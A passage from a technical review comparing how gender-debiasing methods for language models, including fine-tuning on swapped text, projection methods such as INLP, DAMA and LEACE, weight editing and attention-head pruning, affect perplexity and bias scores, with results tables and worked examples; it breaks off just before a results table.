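Overfitting explains the gap between perplexities of 31 and 82 better than the training objective does. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that parameter-efficient tuning preserves language modeling because it keeps the ordinary prediction objective, but full fine-tuning uses the same objective and the same text. They also describe full fine-tuning as prone to overfitting. Parameter-efficient tuning freezes the original weights, which makes it much harder for training to overwrite what the model has already learned.

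For race and religion, 16 vectors were no longer enough, so Xie and Lukasiewicz used 192 to 384 and made the adapters correspondingly larger. The baselines differ from those for gender because the test inputs were shorter.

| Method | GPT-2, race | GPT-2, religion | BERT, race | BERT, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.712 | 32.712 | 4.899 | 6.172 |
| Full fine-tuning | +27.7% | +39.2% | +8.0% | +9.6% |
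| Prefix tuning | +8.1% | +7.7% | −9.2% | −13.0% |
| Prompt tuning | +3.9% | +32.0% | −6.7% | −11.2% |
| Adapter tuning | +9.5% | +21.5% | +0.1% | −0.6% |

The 32% for prompt tuning on religion is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 17.75 perplexity points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

Debiasing can improve perplexity and still make a model more biased. Prompt tuning for religion improved BERT's pseudo-perplexity by 11%, but its CrowS-Pairs score for religion worsened from 62.86 to 83.05. The religion section of the test is small, but a 20-point change still represents about 21 pairs. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect the word lists are the cause, because those for race and religion are shorter than the gender list and contain more ambiguous words.

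### What went wrong with GPT-2?

Surprisingly, training GPT-2 on Wikipedia made it much worse at predicting Wikipedia. Xie and Lukasiewicz investigated this by changing the training text. Their main experiments used single sentences as training examples, averaging about 107 tokens, while GPT-2 was originally trained on much longer passages from web pages.

They therefore tried two other versions. One joined the Wikipedia sentences together and cut them into examples of 1,024 tokens. The other used examples of the same length from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's original training data. These are perplexity costs from one run each:

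| Training text | Full fine-tuning | Prefix | Prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, single sentences | +171.3% | +6.4% | +2.9% | +17.7% |
| Wikipedia, 1,024 tokens | +90.5% | +7.6% | +9.4% | +16.4% |
| OpenWebText, 1,024 tokens | +28.9% | +6.5% | +2.7% | +11.7% |

With full fine-tuning, perplexity is 80.499 after training on single sentences, 56.527 with longer examples, and 38.252 when the text comes from OpenWebText. Single-sentence training raises loss by 1.00 nats per token. Longer examples reduce that increase by 0.35 and the change of source reduces it by another 0.39, which leaves 0.25. So the form and source of the training text account for about three quarters of the increase.

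Example length probably matters because the perplexity test gives GPT-2 inputs of 992 tokens, so most predictions can draw on hundreds of earlier tokens. Training on examples of about 107 tokens gives the model almost no practice at using such long context, and full fine-tuning can overwrite that ability. If so, perplexity should increase most late in each input, but Xie and Lukasiewicz do not report perplexity by position.

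The other tests fit this explanation, because they use short texts and show little damage to the model. After full fine-tuning, GPT-2's perplexity nearly tripled, but its language modeling score on StereoSet fell only from 91.01 to 90.24.

Fact retrieval is even more telling. Xie and Lukasiewicz used LAMA, a set of four collections of short statements with a missing word, and counted how often the right word was among the model's ten most probable answers. These are the results for the gender-debiased models, from one run each:

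| Model | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.88 | 31.10 | 19.01 | 17.48 |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning | 15.10 | 33.04 | 16.47 | 18.18 |
| GPT-2, prefix tuning | 12.56 | 33.38 | 19.42 | 17.83 |
| BERT | 28.69 | 56.87 | 38.77 | 44.59 |
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 21.43 | 53.72 | 37.59 | 47.21 |
| BERT, prefix tuning | 22.54 | 53.64 | 37.42 | 46.56 |

Full fine-tuning improved GPT-2's fact retrieval on three of the four collections. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute such gains to the facts in Wikipedia. Prefix tuning made BERT better at predicting WikiText but worse at retrieving facts on three of the four collections. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how much factual knowledge a model has kept.

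The effect of the source is harder to explain. Xie and Lukasiewicz conclude that text similar to the original training data is better, but the test text is from Wikipedia. One possible reason is that their procedure discards every sentence without a group word. Joining the remaining sentences does not restore the original articles, so even the long Wikipedia examples may have trained GPT-2 to treat consecutive sentences as mostly unrelated.

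The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, probably matters too. In full fine-tuning of GPT-2, it was ten times higher for gender than for race and religion, where perplexity rose by 28% and 39%. Xie and Lukasiewicz chose each rate by its loss on held-out swapped text. For gender, that text consisted of single sentences, so this test could not detect damage to predictions in long passages.

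BERT had an advantage from the start because its original training text included Wikipedia. Short examples also probably do it less harm, because it predicts a hidden token from both sides and the nearest words often provide most of the information it needs. More training on text that resembles the test can therefore lower its pseudo-perplexity, but does not always. CDA lowered it by 8% in Meade and colleagues' survey, whereas full fine-tuning on swapped Wikipedia text raised it by 7% here.

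The changes to the training text that lowered perplexity also weakened the debiasing. With full fine-tuning on OpenWebText, GPT-2's stereotype score was 62.43, almost the same as the original 62.65. Adapter tuning on single sentences lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 56.87 to 51.15, but adapter tuning on long Wikipedia examples raised it to 59.92. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that a few swapped words affect the training loss less when it is averaged over 1,024 tokens.

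### How much do the swaps themselves cost?

To isolate the effect of the swaps, a study needs a second baseline, which is the same model trained further in the same way on the same text without swaps. Xie and Lukasiewicz compare their debiased models only with the original ones, so their 176% increase in perplexity combines the effect of the swaps with the effect of training GPT-2 on single sentences from Wikipedia.

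The missing baseline can also make a method look better than it is. Prefix tuning lowered BERT's pseudo-perplexity by 14%, but prefix tuning on unswapped Wikipedia text might have lowered it more. In that case, the swaps would have raised pseudo-perplexity, but the extra training would have lowered it by a larger amount.

Görge and colleagues make this argument about bias scores. They fine-tuned three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on at most 50 million tokens of web text, news and Wikipedia, in both original and debiased versions. They measured performance with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, instead of perplexity. Fine-tuning lowered the HellaSwag score by 3.5 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B and by 6.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the apparent debiasing came from fine-tuning alone. On one bias test, Llama 3.1 8B scored better after training on unaltered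 text than after training on text debiased with standard CDA.

The best estimate of the swaps' effect alone is still the oldest, from Lu and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on the same articles with and without swapped copies. Perplexity differed by 0.3% to 0.8%. Their network was small and of a type that few people use now, so the exact figure may not apply to other models. But the difference was so small that the swaps probably caused only a small part of GPT-2's 176% increase. Gupta and colleagues' result supports this, since further training with swapped copies raised perplexity by only 5.7% in a GPT-2 model of the same size.

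### Training toward a chosen distribution

Some recent work trains directly on the model's gender preferences instead of on balanced text. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, first choose a target for each profession, which can be an equal split between men and women or the split in United States labor statistics. For dental assistants, the labor statistics give 8% men and 92% women.

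They then put the profession into short template sentences with male and female words, and turn the model's scores for these sentences into a predicted split. The loss for a profession measures how far the prediction is from the target:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} p_{\text{target}}(g)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{target}}(g)}{p_{\text{model}}(g)}$$

Here $g$ is male or female. If a model predicts an equal split for dental assistants and the target is the real split, the loss is about 0.21. The loss is zero when the prediction matches the target. Bias is the average loss over all professions in the test.

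Shrestha and Srinivasan applied this to two Llama models by training small added matrices while the original weights stayed frozen. The target was the real-world split. Perplexity is on the WikiText-103 test set:

| Model | Perplexity before | After | Reported cost | Bias before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 16.9 | 17.4 | +3.0% | 0.123 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.5 | 12.6 | +1.3% | 0.118 | 0.051 |

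The training did little harm to perplexity, but it did not make the models more even-handed in StereoSet's sense. Both models were already very close to an equal split on this measure, and the training moved them away from it, toward the real proportions. A benchmark that treats 50% as ideal could well count that as added bias.

Perplexity rose more on GAP, a collection of passages with gendered pronouns, by 6.1% for the smaller model and 4.2% for the larger. That would make sense if the damage is concentrated around gendered words, because averaging over whole Wikipedia articles would dilute it.

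For masked models, Shrestha and Srinivasan report the prediction loss instead of pseudo-perplexity. With an equal split as the target, the loss of BERT's base version on WikiText-103 rose only from 0.438 to 0.449. They also tested AttenD, an older method that trains attention heads to give equal attention to words such as "he" and "she". AttenD reduced the measured bias about as well, but it raised the loss to 10.8, which is worse than the loss of about 10.3 that BERT would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

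It helps to keep rewarding ordinary word prediction during debiasing. When Shrestha and Srinivasan trained BERT-large toward the real-world split, its loss on WikiText-103 rose by 53%. Adding a loss term for predicting the words of the template sentences cut that increase to 22%, and bias fell by 65% instead of 60%.

### A perplexity that does not measure prediction of WikiText

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a large increase in perplexity from debiasing. The method puts 50 trainable vectors in front of the input, as in prompt tuning, and trains them so that the model imitates a debiased one. With these vectors, the share of Llama 2 7B's responses containing gendered words fell from 29% to 1%, and its perplexity rose 39%, from 5.23 to 7.27.

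Arif and colleagues got the 39% figure by having the debiased model write text and measuring how well a standard Llama 2 7B could predict it. This measures how predictable the model's writing is, rather than how well it predicts other people's writing, as WikiText perplexity does. Either can change without the other, so the 39% is not comparable to the other costs here.

Predictable writing isn't necessarily good either. Arif and colleagues print two responses from a debiased Vicuna 7B, one to a prompt about a friend who likes the color gray and one to a prompt about a friend who likes collecting. The responses are almost word for word the same, describing a sociable person who loves to travel, and neither mentions gray or collecting.

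## What does it cost to project gender out of a model's representations or weights?

Projecting out gender lowered one LLaMA model's perplexity on WikiText by 4% and raised GPT-2's by 117%, and some papers report far larger increases. Projection removes information, without retraining the model, from vectors that the rest of the model still uses. The change in perplexity depends largely on what else the model used that information to predict.

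### A two-dimensional example

As a reminder, projection replaces a vector $v$ with $v - (v \cdot b)\,b$, where $b$ is the gender direction.

A hypothetical model represents each position in a text with two numbers. The first encodes gender and the second encodes tense, with positive values for the past. If a researcher has found the exact gender direction, (1, 0), projecting it out of the vector (1, 2) gives (0, 2). This removes gender and leaves tense unchanged.

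Now suppose the estimated direction is (0.8, 0.6), because the examples behind the estimate differed in tense as well as gender. The dot product is 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2, so projection gives

$$(1, 2) - 2\,(0.8, 0.6) = (-0.6, 0.8)$$

The tense component has lost more than half its size. Gender hasn't disappeared either, but has changed sign.

Projecting out gender raises perplexity if it also removes information the model uses to predict the next word, such as tense. Suppose the next word is "walked", the only alternative is "walks", and the model gives "walked" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2t})$, where $t$ is the tense component. If the projection shrinks $t$ from 2 to 0.8, the probability falls from 98% to 83%, and the log-loss on that word rises from 0.018 to 0.184 nats.

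Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions and rarely store one property per dimension. The layers that process the edited vectors also keep the weights they learned with the original ones. In an extreme case of this mismatch, a recurrent network's perplexity rose to 13.5 times its original value after Lu and colleagues edited its word embeddings.

### How SentenceDebias and INLP find their directions

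SentenceDebias makes sentence pairs by swapping words from a list of pairs such as he/she, so the difference between the two sentences' vectors should mostly reflect gender. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most, then projects out the first few.

A swap can change more than gender, however. The list that Meade and colleagues used includes dude/chick, lord/lady and sir/maam. A chick is also a young bird, "Lord" can refer to God, and "maam" without its apostrophe is an unusual spelling. The difference vectors include these other differences, and a principal component can't separate them from gender. Meade and colleagues also computed each sentence's vector by averaging over its tokens, whereas perplexity depends on the vector at every position, so a direction that matters little to the average may still matter a lot to the prediction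 of the next word. This may partly explain why SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, although it barely affected BERT's.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier to find the directions instead. In each round of its method, INLP, a linear classifier learns to predict gender from the dot products between the input vector and one or more weight vectors. INLP then projects every input vector onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors whose dot products with all the weight vectors are zero. After this projection, the classifier makes the same prediction for every input. The rounds continue until no linear classifier can predict gender better than guessing.

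One round of INLP is rarely enough to remove gender, which Ravfogel and colleagues found is carried by dozens to hundreds of directions. In a test on word embeddings, a linear classifier could at first separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy fell to 49.3%. INLP only protects against linear classifiers, however, and a small neural network could still tell the words apart with 85% accuracy.

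A classifier uses whatever separates its training examples. Meade and colleagues trained theirs to sort Wikipedia sentences by whether they contain male words, female words or neither. If the sentences with male words are more often about sports or war, the classifier uses those topics too, and projection removes some of the information about them. The problem probably gets worse in later rounds, because earlier rounds have already removed the clearest signs of gender.

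*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports this suspicion. It compares 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings with a single projection based on the average vectors of the two groups. The single projection made gender about as hard for a linear classifier to detect, and it disturbed the similarities between unrelated words less. Most of INLP's effects on the embeddings came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so the later rounds were mainly changing something else. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) adds that every projection shortens the vectors, so they shrink towards zero over many rounds.

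The increase in perplexity depends on more than the number of directions removed. A three-way classifier has three weight vectors, so each round of INLP can remove up to three directions. The ten rounds on GPT-2 removed at most 30 of its 768 dimensions, or 4%, but perplexity rose by 41%. Running more rounds was unstable, and some papers have reported extremely high perplexities for INLP.

Ravfogel and colleagues expected INLP to do some damage. When they used it to make a classification network fairer, they retrained the network's last layer on the projected vectors. Meade and colleagues did no such retraining in their perplexity tests, so GPT-2's output layer received vectors unlike any it was trained on.

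### DAMA: projecting gender out of the weights

SentenceDebias and INLP edit a model's vectors while it runs. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) introduces DAMA, which builds the projection into the weights instead and leaves the number of parameters and the running time unchanged. The paper tests DAMA on the original LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters.

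They first used causal tracing to look for the parts of the model that carry stereotypes. They gave the model a prompt such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and recorded its internal signals. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the word "lifeguard", which hides the profession from the model. They repeated this noisy run many times, each time restoring the original output of one component at one position. If the model's preference for "he" or "she" returns, that component helps to carry it.

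The strongest effects came from the feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately after the attention heads have gathered information from other positions. Both early and mid-upper layers had an effect. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the mid-upper ones because they seemed to carry less information about factual gender, such as the fact that a king is male. In the 7B model, they edited layers 21 to 29 of 32.

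The next step is to find the gender directions in each layer. For every prompt, the method searches for the layer output that would make the model predict "he", and does the same for "she" and "they". The search also penalizes changes to the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. The vectors it finds serve as gendered targets. The method then uses partial least squares to find the directions in the layer's actual outputs that best track these targets.

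They kept the leading 256 directions in the 7B model, out of 4,096 dimensions. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $B$, and $W$ is the layer's output weight matrix, the edited weights are

$$W' = \left(I - B\,(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top\right)W$$

With a single column of length one, this is the same projection as in the two-dimensional example. The edited layer's output has no component along the chosen directions, whatever its input.

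### What DAMA cost

To measure bias, Limisiewicz and colleagues took the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" after each prompt, and fitted it with a linear equation:

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

Here $x_s$ is how stereotypically male people consider the profession and $x_f$ is how male it is by definition, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The coefficient $a_s$ measures the effect of stereotypes, and $a_f$ that of factual gender. A lifeguard has an $x_s$ of 0.6 and an $x_f$ of 0. For LLaMA 7B, the equation predicts that "he" is 21 percentage points more probable than "she" after the lifeguard prompt. DAMA reduces the predicted difference to less than one point.

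The table also includes WinoBias, a test in which the model decides which of two professions a pronoun refers to. The gap is the model's accuracy when the answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't, in percentage points. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-103.

| LLaMA | Perplexity | Cost | Stereotype effect $a_s$ | WinoBias gap | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.1 → 28.9 | +10.7% | 0.235 → −0.005 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 71.9 → 69.3 |
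| 13B | 19.8 → 21.0 | +6.1% | 0.270 → 0.148 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 71.4 → 68.6 |
| 30B | 20.5 → 19.6 | −4.4% | 0.265 → 0.105 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 68.4 → 65.7 |
| 65B | 19.5 → 20.1 | +3.1% | 0.249 → 0.185 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 69.5 → 67.1 |

DAMA's edits to the 7B and 65B models were not equally strong, so comparing them doesn't establish that larger models tolerate projection better. DAMA eliminated the stereotype effect in the 7B model but reduced it by only a quarter in the 65B model. Limisiewicz and colleagues also used different settings. In the 65B model, they edited 20 layers and removed 2,048 of 8,192 dimensions, a far larger share than in the 7B model.

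The improvement at 30B is hard to explain. The edited 7B model's perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.2 across five random seeds, so the fall of 0.9 at 30B is probably not due to the seed. But the unedited 30B model predicted WikiText worse than the 13B model, which is unusual for a larger model of the same family, so I would put little weight on the 30B row.

DAMA reduced bias much less on StereoSet than on the pronoun prompts. Even in the 7B model, where the stereotype effect vanished on those prompts, the StereoSet stereotype score fell by only 2.6 points and stayed far above 50%. DAMA found its directions with prompts about professions and pronouns, and much of StereoSet tests other things.

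Performance on other tasks follows a different pattern from perplexity. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of school science questions (ARC), on a test that combines science facts with common knowledge (OpenBookQA), and on a broad exam covering 57 subjects (MMLU):

| LLaMA | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
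| 13B | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 30B | −1.3 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| 65B | −6.2 | −4.0 | −2.4 | – |

The 7B model's perplexity increased the most, but it lost at most one point on any test. The 65B model's perplexity rose by only 3%, but it lost 6.2 points on ARC Easy, so a small increase in perplexity did not mean that the edit was harmless. Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that DAMA does not affect question answering, which fits the 7B results but not the 65B results.

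DAMA also removed much of the factual gender it was supposed to spare. In the 7B model, $a_f$ fell from 0.320 to 0.038. After "The boy stayed up because", the original model gave "he" a probability of 54%, while the edited model gave it 9%, less than it gave "of" or "the".

Errors like this raise perplexity, since Wikipedia has many articles about people whose gender is clear from the text, but they can't easily explain the whole increase. The fall in probability from 54% to 9% adds 1.79 nats to the loss on that word, while the average loss on WikiText-103 rose by 0.10 nats per token. About one token in 18 would need an increase that large to produce the average, and gendered pronouns are probably much rarer than that. The removed directions must have helped with other predictions too.

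Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that editing more layers or removing more dimensions generally reduced bias further but raised perplexity. However, editing the last two layers made both bias and perplexity worse. Causal tracing suggests this is because the last layers in the original model tend to counteract bias from earlier ones.

### MEMIT and LoRA

Limisiewicz and colleagues compared DAMA with two other ways of changing the same nine layers of LLaMA 7B. MEMIT edits many individual facts in a model's weights. LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient tuning, trains two small matrices for each weight matrix and adds their product to it. In both cases, the training goal was to predict a randomly chosen pronoun after each stereotypical prompt.

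| Method | Perplexity | Cost | Stereotype effect $a_s$ | Factual effect $a_f$ | Stereotype score | Language modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 26.1 | – | 0.235 | 0.320 | 71.9 | 95.5 |
| DAMA | 28.9 | +10.7% | −0.005 | 0.038 | 69.3 | 95.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.1 | 0.0% | 0.209 | 0.282 | 72.0 | 95.6 |
| LoRA | 51.1 | +95.8% | 0.144 | 0.261 | 62.9 | 89.0 |

MEMIT didn't raise perplexity, but it also reduced gender bias very little. Limisiewicz and colleagues think it changed how the model responds to the professions in the training prompts, but that the change didn't carry over to the new professions in the test.

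LoRA lowered the stereotype score by 9 points, far more than DAMA, but it nearly doubled perplexity and lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 57.2% to 45.6%. Some of its improvement on StereoSet may therefore come from general damage to the model.

This comparison doesn't show that LoRA is inherently harmful. The LoRA training here rewarded random pronouns and did nothing to preserve ordinary predictions, whereas DAMA's search for gendered targets penalized changes to those predictions. Shrestha and Srinivasan also trained small added matrices, but with a different goal, and raised the perplexity of two newer Llama models by only 1% to 3%.

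### Can an edit keep factual gender?

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) changes DAMA to remove stereotyped gender associations, such as "salesperson" with men, while keeping factual ones, such as "king" with men. The new version, 2DAMA, replaces partial least squares with least-squares concept erasure (LEACE).

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, started by asking exactly when a linear classifier can't detect a property. They proved that this happens when every group has the same average vector, or equivalently, when no component of the vectors has any covariance with the group label. Many edits achieve this. Setting every vector to zero would do it, for example, but would destroy everything else. LEACE is the linear edit that achieves it with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

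$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector. The matrix $W$ (not the weight matrix) whitens the data, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the group, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

The whitening step makes LEACE different from ordinary projection. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated components with variances of 1 and 9, and gender shifts both by the same amount. If a vector differs from the average by (0, 3), ordinary projection along the direction of the gender shift changes that difference to (−1.5, 1.5), which halves the second component. LEACE changes it to (−0.3, 2.7), because it gives less weight to the second component, which varies a lot for reasons unrelated to gender. Both methods make the two groups' averages equal,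 but the mean squared change over all vectors is 1.8 for LEACE and 5 for ordinary projection.

2DAMA adds a filter. It measures how strongly each direction varies with stereotypes and with factual gender, the latter using 13 pairs such as king and queen. It then leaves alone a few directions that mainly carry factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested the original DAMA, DAMA with LEACE and the full 2DAMA on Llama 2, again with WikiText-103:

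| Model | Method | Perplexity | Cost | Stereotype effect $a_s$ | Factual effect $a_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None (baseline) | 21.28 | – | 0.234 | 0.311 |
| | DAMA | 21.51 | +1.1% | 0.144 | 0.205 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 23.81 | +11.9% | 0.118 | 0.171 |
| | 2DAMA | 23.66 | +11.2% | 0.128 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | None (baseline) | 19.68 | – | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| | DAMA | 18.94 | −3.8% | 0.099 | 0.160 |
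| | DAMA with LEACE | 19.67 | −0.1% | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| | 2DAMA | 19.90 | +1.1% | 0.119 | 0.206 |

The method with the smallest-change guarantee still gives both models a higher perplexity than the original DAMA does. There are two likely reasons. First, LEACE removes all linear information about the property, however many directions that takes, while the original DAMA removes a fixed number. Second, the guarantee covers only the data used for the estimate, which here comes from 11 sentence templates filled with 219 professions, so the smallest change for "The salesperson laughed because" may not be the smallest for an encyclopedia article.

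2DAMA only partly preserved factual gender. In the 13B model, it kept 12 to 22 directions per layer that LEACE would have removed, but it still erased 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender, along with about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes. Keeping those directions did not clearly improve perplexity, which was slightly lower than with LEACE alone on the 7B model and slightly higher on the 13B model.

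The original DAMA raised perplexity by 10.7% on LLaMA 7B and 1.1% on Llama 2 7B, with the same number of layers and dimensions. Its effect on Llama 2 was much weaker, reducing $a_s$ by 38% instead of eliminating it. The same settings can evidently remove very different amounts of gender from two similar models.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited Llama 3 8B but did not report its perplexity, because its vocabulary differs from Llama 2's. They could still have compared Llama 3's perplexity before and after the edit, since the different vocabulary only rules out comparing the two models. 2DAMA reduced Llama 3's $a_s$ from 0.262 to 0.140 and lowered its accuracy on the two ARC sets by 3.6 and 2.0 points. Accuracy fell more than on either Llama 2 model, and they suggest that they may have edited too many layers.

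### BiasEdit

BiasEdit also changes the weights of feed-forward layers, but it learns the change instead of calculating a projection. Xu and colleagues train a small editor network for each layer they want to change. The network turns the gradient of a debiasing loss into an adjustment to the layer's weights. This gradient indicates how each weight affects the difference between a stereotypical sentence and its anti-stereotypical counterpart.

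One part of the training loss rewards equal treatment of the two sentences. The other, the retention loss, penalizes any change in how the model treats a meaningless version, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys."

Xu and colleagues report StereoSet's language modeling score instead of WikiText perplexity. For gender, the results were:

| Model | Stereotype score | Change in language modeling score |
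|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.58 → 49.42 | −8.82 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.25 → 48.59 | −4.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.19 → 46.24 | −8.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.25 → 49.18 | −13.42 |

BiasEdit brings the stereotype score much closer to 50% than DAMA does, but it was trained on items from StereoSet, the same collection as its test items. The training and test items are different but have the same format.

The 13-point drop on Llama 3 is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the method has little to no effect on language modeling. The score should even favor BiasEdit, because the retention loss trains the model on the kind of meaningless sentence that the score uses. Without that loss, the score fell by 52 points on GPT-2 medium and 29 on Gemma. Other tests suggest milder damage. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and by less than two points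 on two other tests. No formula converts any of these drops into an increase in perplexity.

Xu and colleagues also found that editing the first few layers harmed the language modeling score more than editing the last few, especially on Mistral and Llama 3. An early change passes through more layers, so it has more chances to disturb unrelated predictions. This is consistent with DAMA editing mid-upper layers, although the two methods differ in whether they edit the very last ones.

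### Results from 2026

*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* applies projection to a much smaller part of the model. Its method, ROBIN, ranks attention heads by how sensitive they are to sentence pairs that differ only in gendered pronouns. It then removes four directions from the output of each of the top 20 heads. On WikiText-2, this raised perplexity by 5.9% for GPT-2 and 7.2% for the smaller DistilGPT-2. Pseudo-perplexity rose by 6.8% for DistilBERT and fell by 1.1% for BERT.

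ROBIN reduced the average difference between the two pronouns' probabilities by 36% on GPT-2 and 58% on BERT. But it used the same WinoBias sentences to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the result. On StereoSet, the stereotype score rose slightly for all four models. Projection still did less harm than completely removing the same number of heads, which raised GPT-2's perplexity by 35%.

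Papers on newer models often measure something other than perplexity. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests whether classifiers can still do a useful task with the edited vectors, and *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports task accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both approaches make sense if the vectors will feed a classifier, but they don't show how well the edited model would predict text.

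*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) uses perplexity as a limit, comparing methods at settings that keep it within 1.15 times the original. With the paper's weight edit, 82.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were non-sexist, compared with 12.5% for steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal states as it runs. On Phi-4-mini, prompting the model to be fair did slightly better than the edit (97.5% against 95.0%) without changing the weights.

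## What does it cost to switch off attention heads or weights?

Switching off attention heads to reduce bias has raised GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 by 19% to 35% and Llama 2 7B's by 0% to 7%. The increase depends mainly on how many heads are switched off and which ones. Switching off a head removes everything it contributes, whereas projection removes only a few directions from a vector. People usually remove individual weights to compress a model, and reducing bias at the same time adds very little to the perplexity.

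### Removing one head

Each head in a transformer layer produces a short vector at every position. The layer multiplies each vector by that head's block of weights and adds up the results. To switch off a head, researchers set its vector to zero, which leaves the other heads' contributions in the same layer unchanged. As with projection, they don't retrain the later layers to adapt.

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, score every head by switching it off alone and measuring the model again:

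$$z_{\text{ppl}}(h) = \text{PPL}_{\text{with } h} - \text{PPL}_{\text{without } h} \qquad z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{bias}_{\text{with } h} - \text{bias}_{\text{without } h}$$

A negative $z_{\text{ppl}}$ means that perplexity rises without the head, so the head helps with prediction. A positive $z_{\text{bias}}$ means that bias falls without the head.

Perplexity is measured on WikiText-2. The bias score, which Dasu and colleagues also use, is based on the toxicity of the model's continuations of prompts from HolisticBias, a collection of 566,000 prompts such as "I love being Jewish." Toxicity runs from 0 to 1. If continuations about one group average 0.6 and those about another average 0.8, the overall average is 0.7, and the bias is the sum of the two groups' distances from it, 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

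This score can fall because the model treats the groups more equally or because its text becomes less toxic overall. If pruning halves both groups' toxicity, to 0.3 and 0.4, the bias score halves to 0.1, although the second group still gets a third more toxicity than the first.

### Fairness-aware structured pruning

Zayed and colleagues' method, FASP, first protects the heads that matter most for perplexity, up to a fixed share of the total. It then ranks the rest by $z_{\text{bias}}$ and removes those that add most to bias. In GPT-2, which has 144 heads, protecting 30% leaves 101 candidates, and pruning 10% of all heads removes 14 of them.

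Protecting more heads keeps perplexity lower but leaves fewer biased heads to remove. Zayed and colleagues tried protecting 20% to 70% of heads and settled on 30% for five of their six models and 60% for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Ranking heads by bias alone usually reduced bias further but often raised perplexity to unacceptable levels. Ranking them by perplexity alone did not reduce bias consistently.

"Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers" reports that its method, FASP, reduced gender bias by 19% on DistilGPT-2, 19.5% on GPT-2, 39.5% and 34.7% on two sizes of GPT-Neo, 23% on GPT-J and 8% on Llama 2, with only a slight loss in language modeling performance. Removing heads to reduce gender bias also tended to reduce bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation. The effect on religious bias was less consistent, with a slight increase on DistilGPT-2.

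FASP's main weakness is that it tests heads one at a time. If two heads both copy a person's name from earlier in an article, removing either one does little harm because the other still copies it. Both therefore look dispensable, but removing both could raise perplexity sharply. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of their individual effects, but found the scores useful anyway.

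### Attention Pruning

Dasu and colleagues designed Attention Pruning to search for good combinations of heads to switch off. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so there are $2^{1024}$ combinations, and testing one takes about 13 minutes on their hardware.

Dasu and colleagues therefore trained two small neural networks, one to predict the bias score and the other to predict perplexity. The input to each is a list of ones and zeros that shows which heads are off. To get training data, they switched off random sets of heads in each model and measured both scores, using about 27,000 sets for Llama 2 and up to 57,000 for the smaller models. The trained networks can make predictions for almost 3,000 sets per second on an ordinary processor.

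The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random set of heads, then repeatedly switches one head on or off and calculates a cost:

$$\text{cost} = \epsilon \cdot \text{predicted bias} + (1-\epsilon) \cdot \text{predicted perplexity}$$

The weight $\epsilon$ sets the importance of reducing bias. The search keeps any change that lowers the cost, and it keeps a change that raises the cost by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls over time. Accepting some bad changes early helps because the path to a better set may lead through a worse one. After three hours, the researchers switch off the best set in the real model and measure its actual bias and perplexity.

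The table gives their results for gender bias and WikiText-2, along with their own rerun of FASP:

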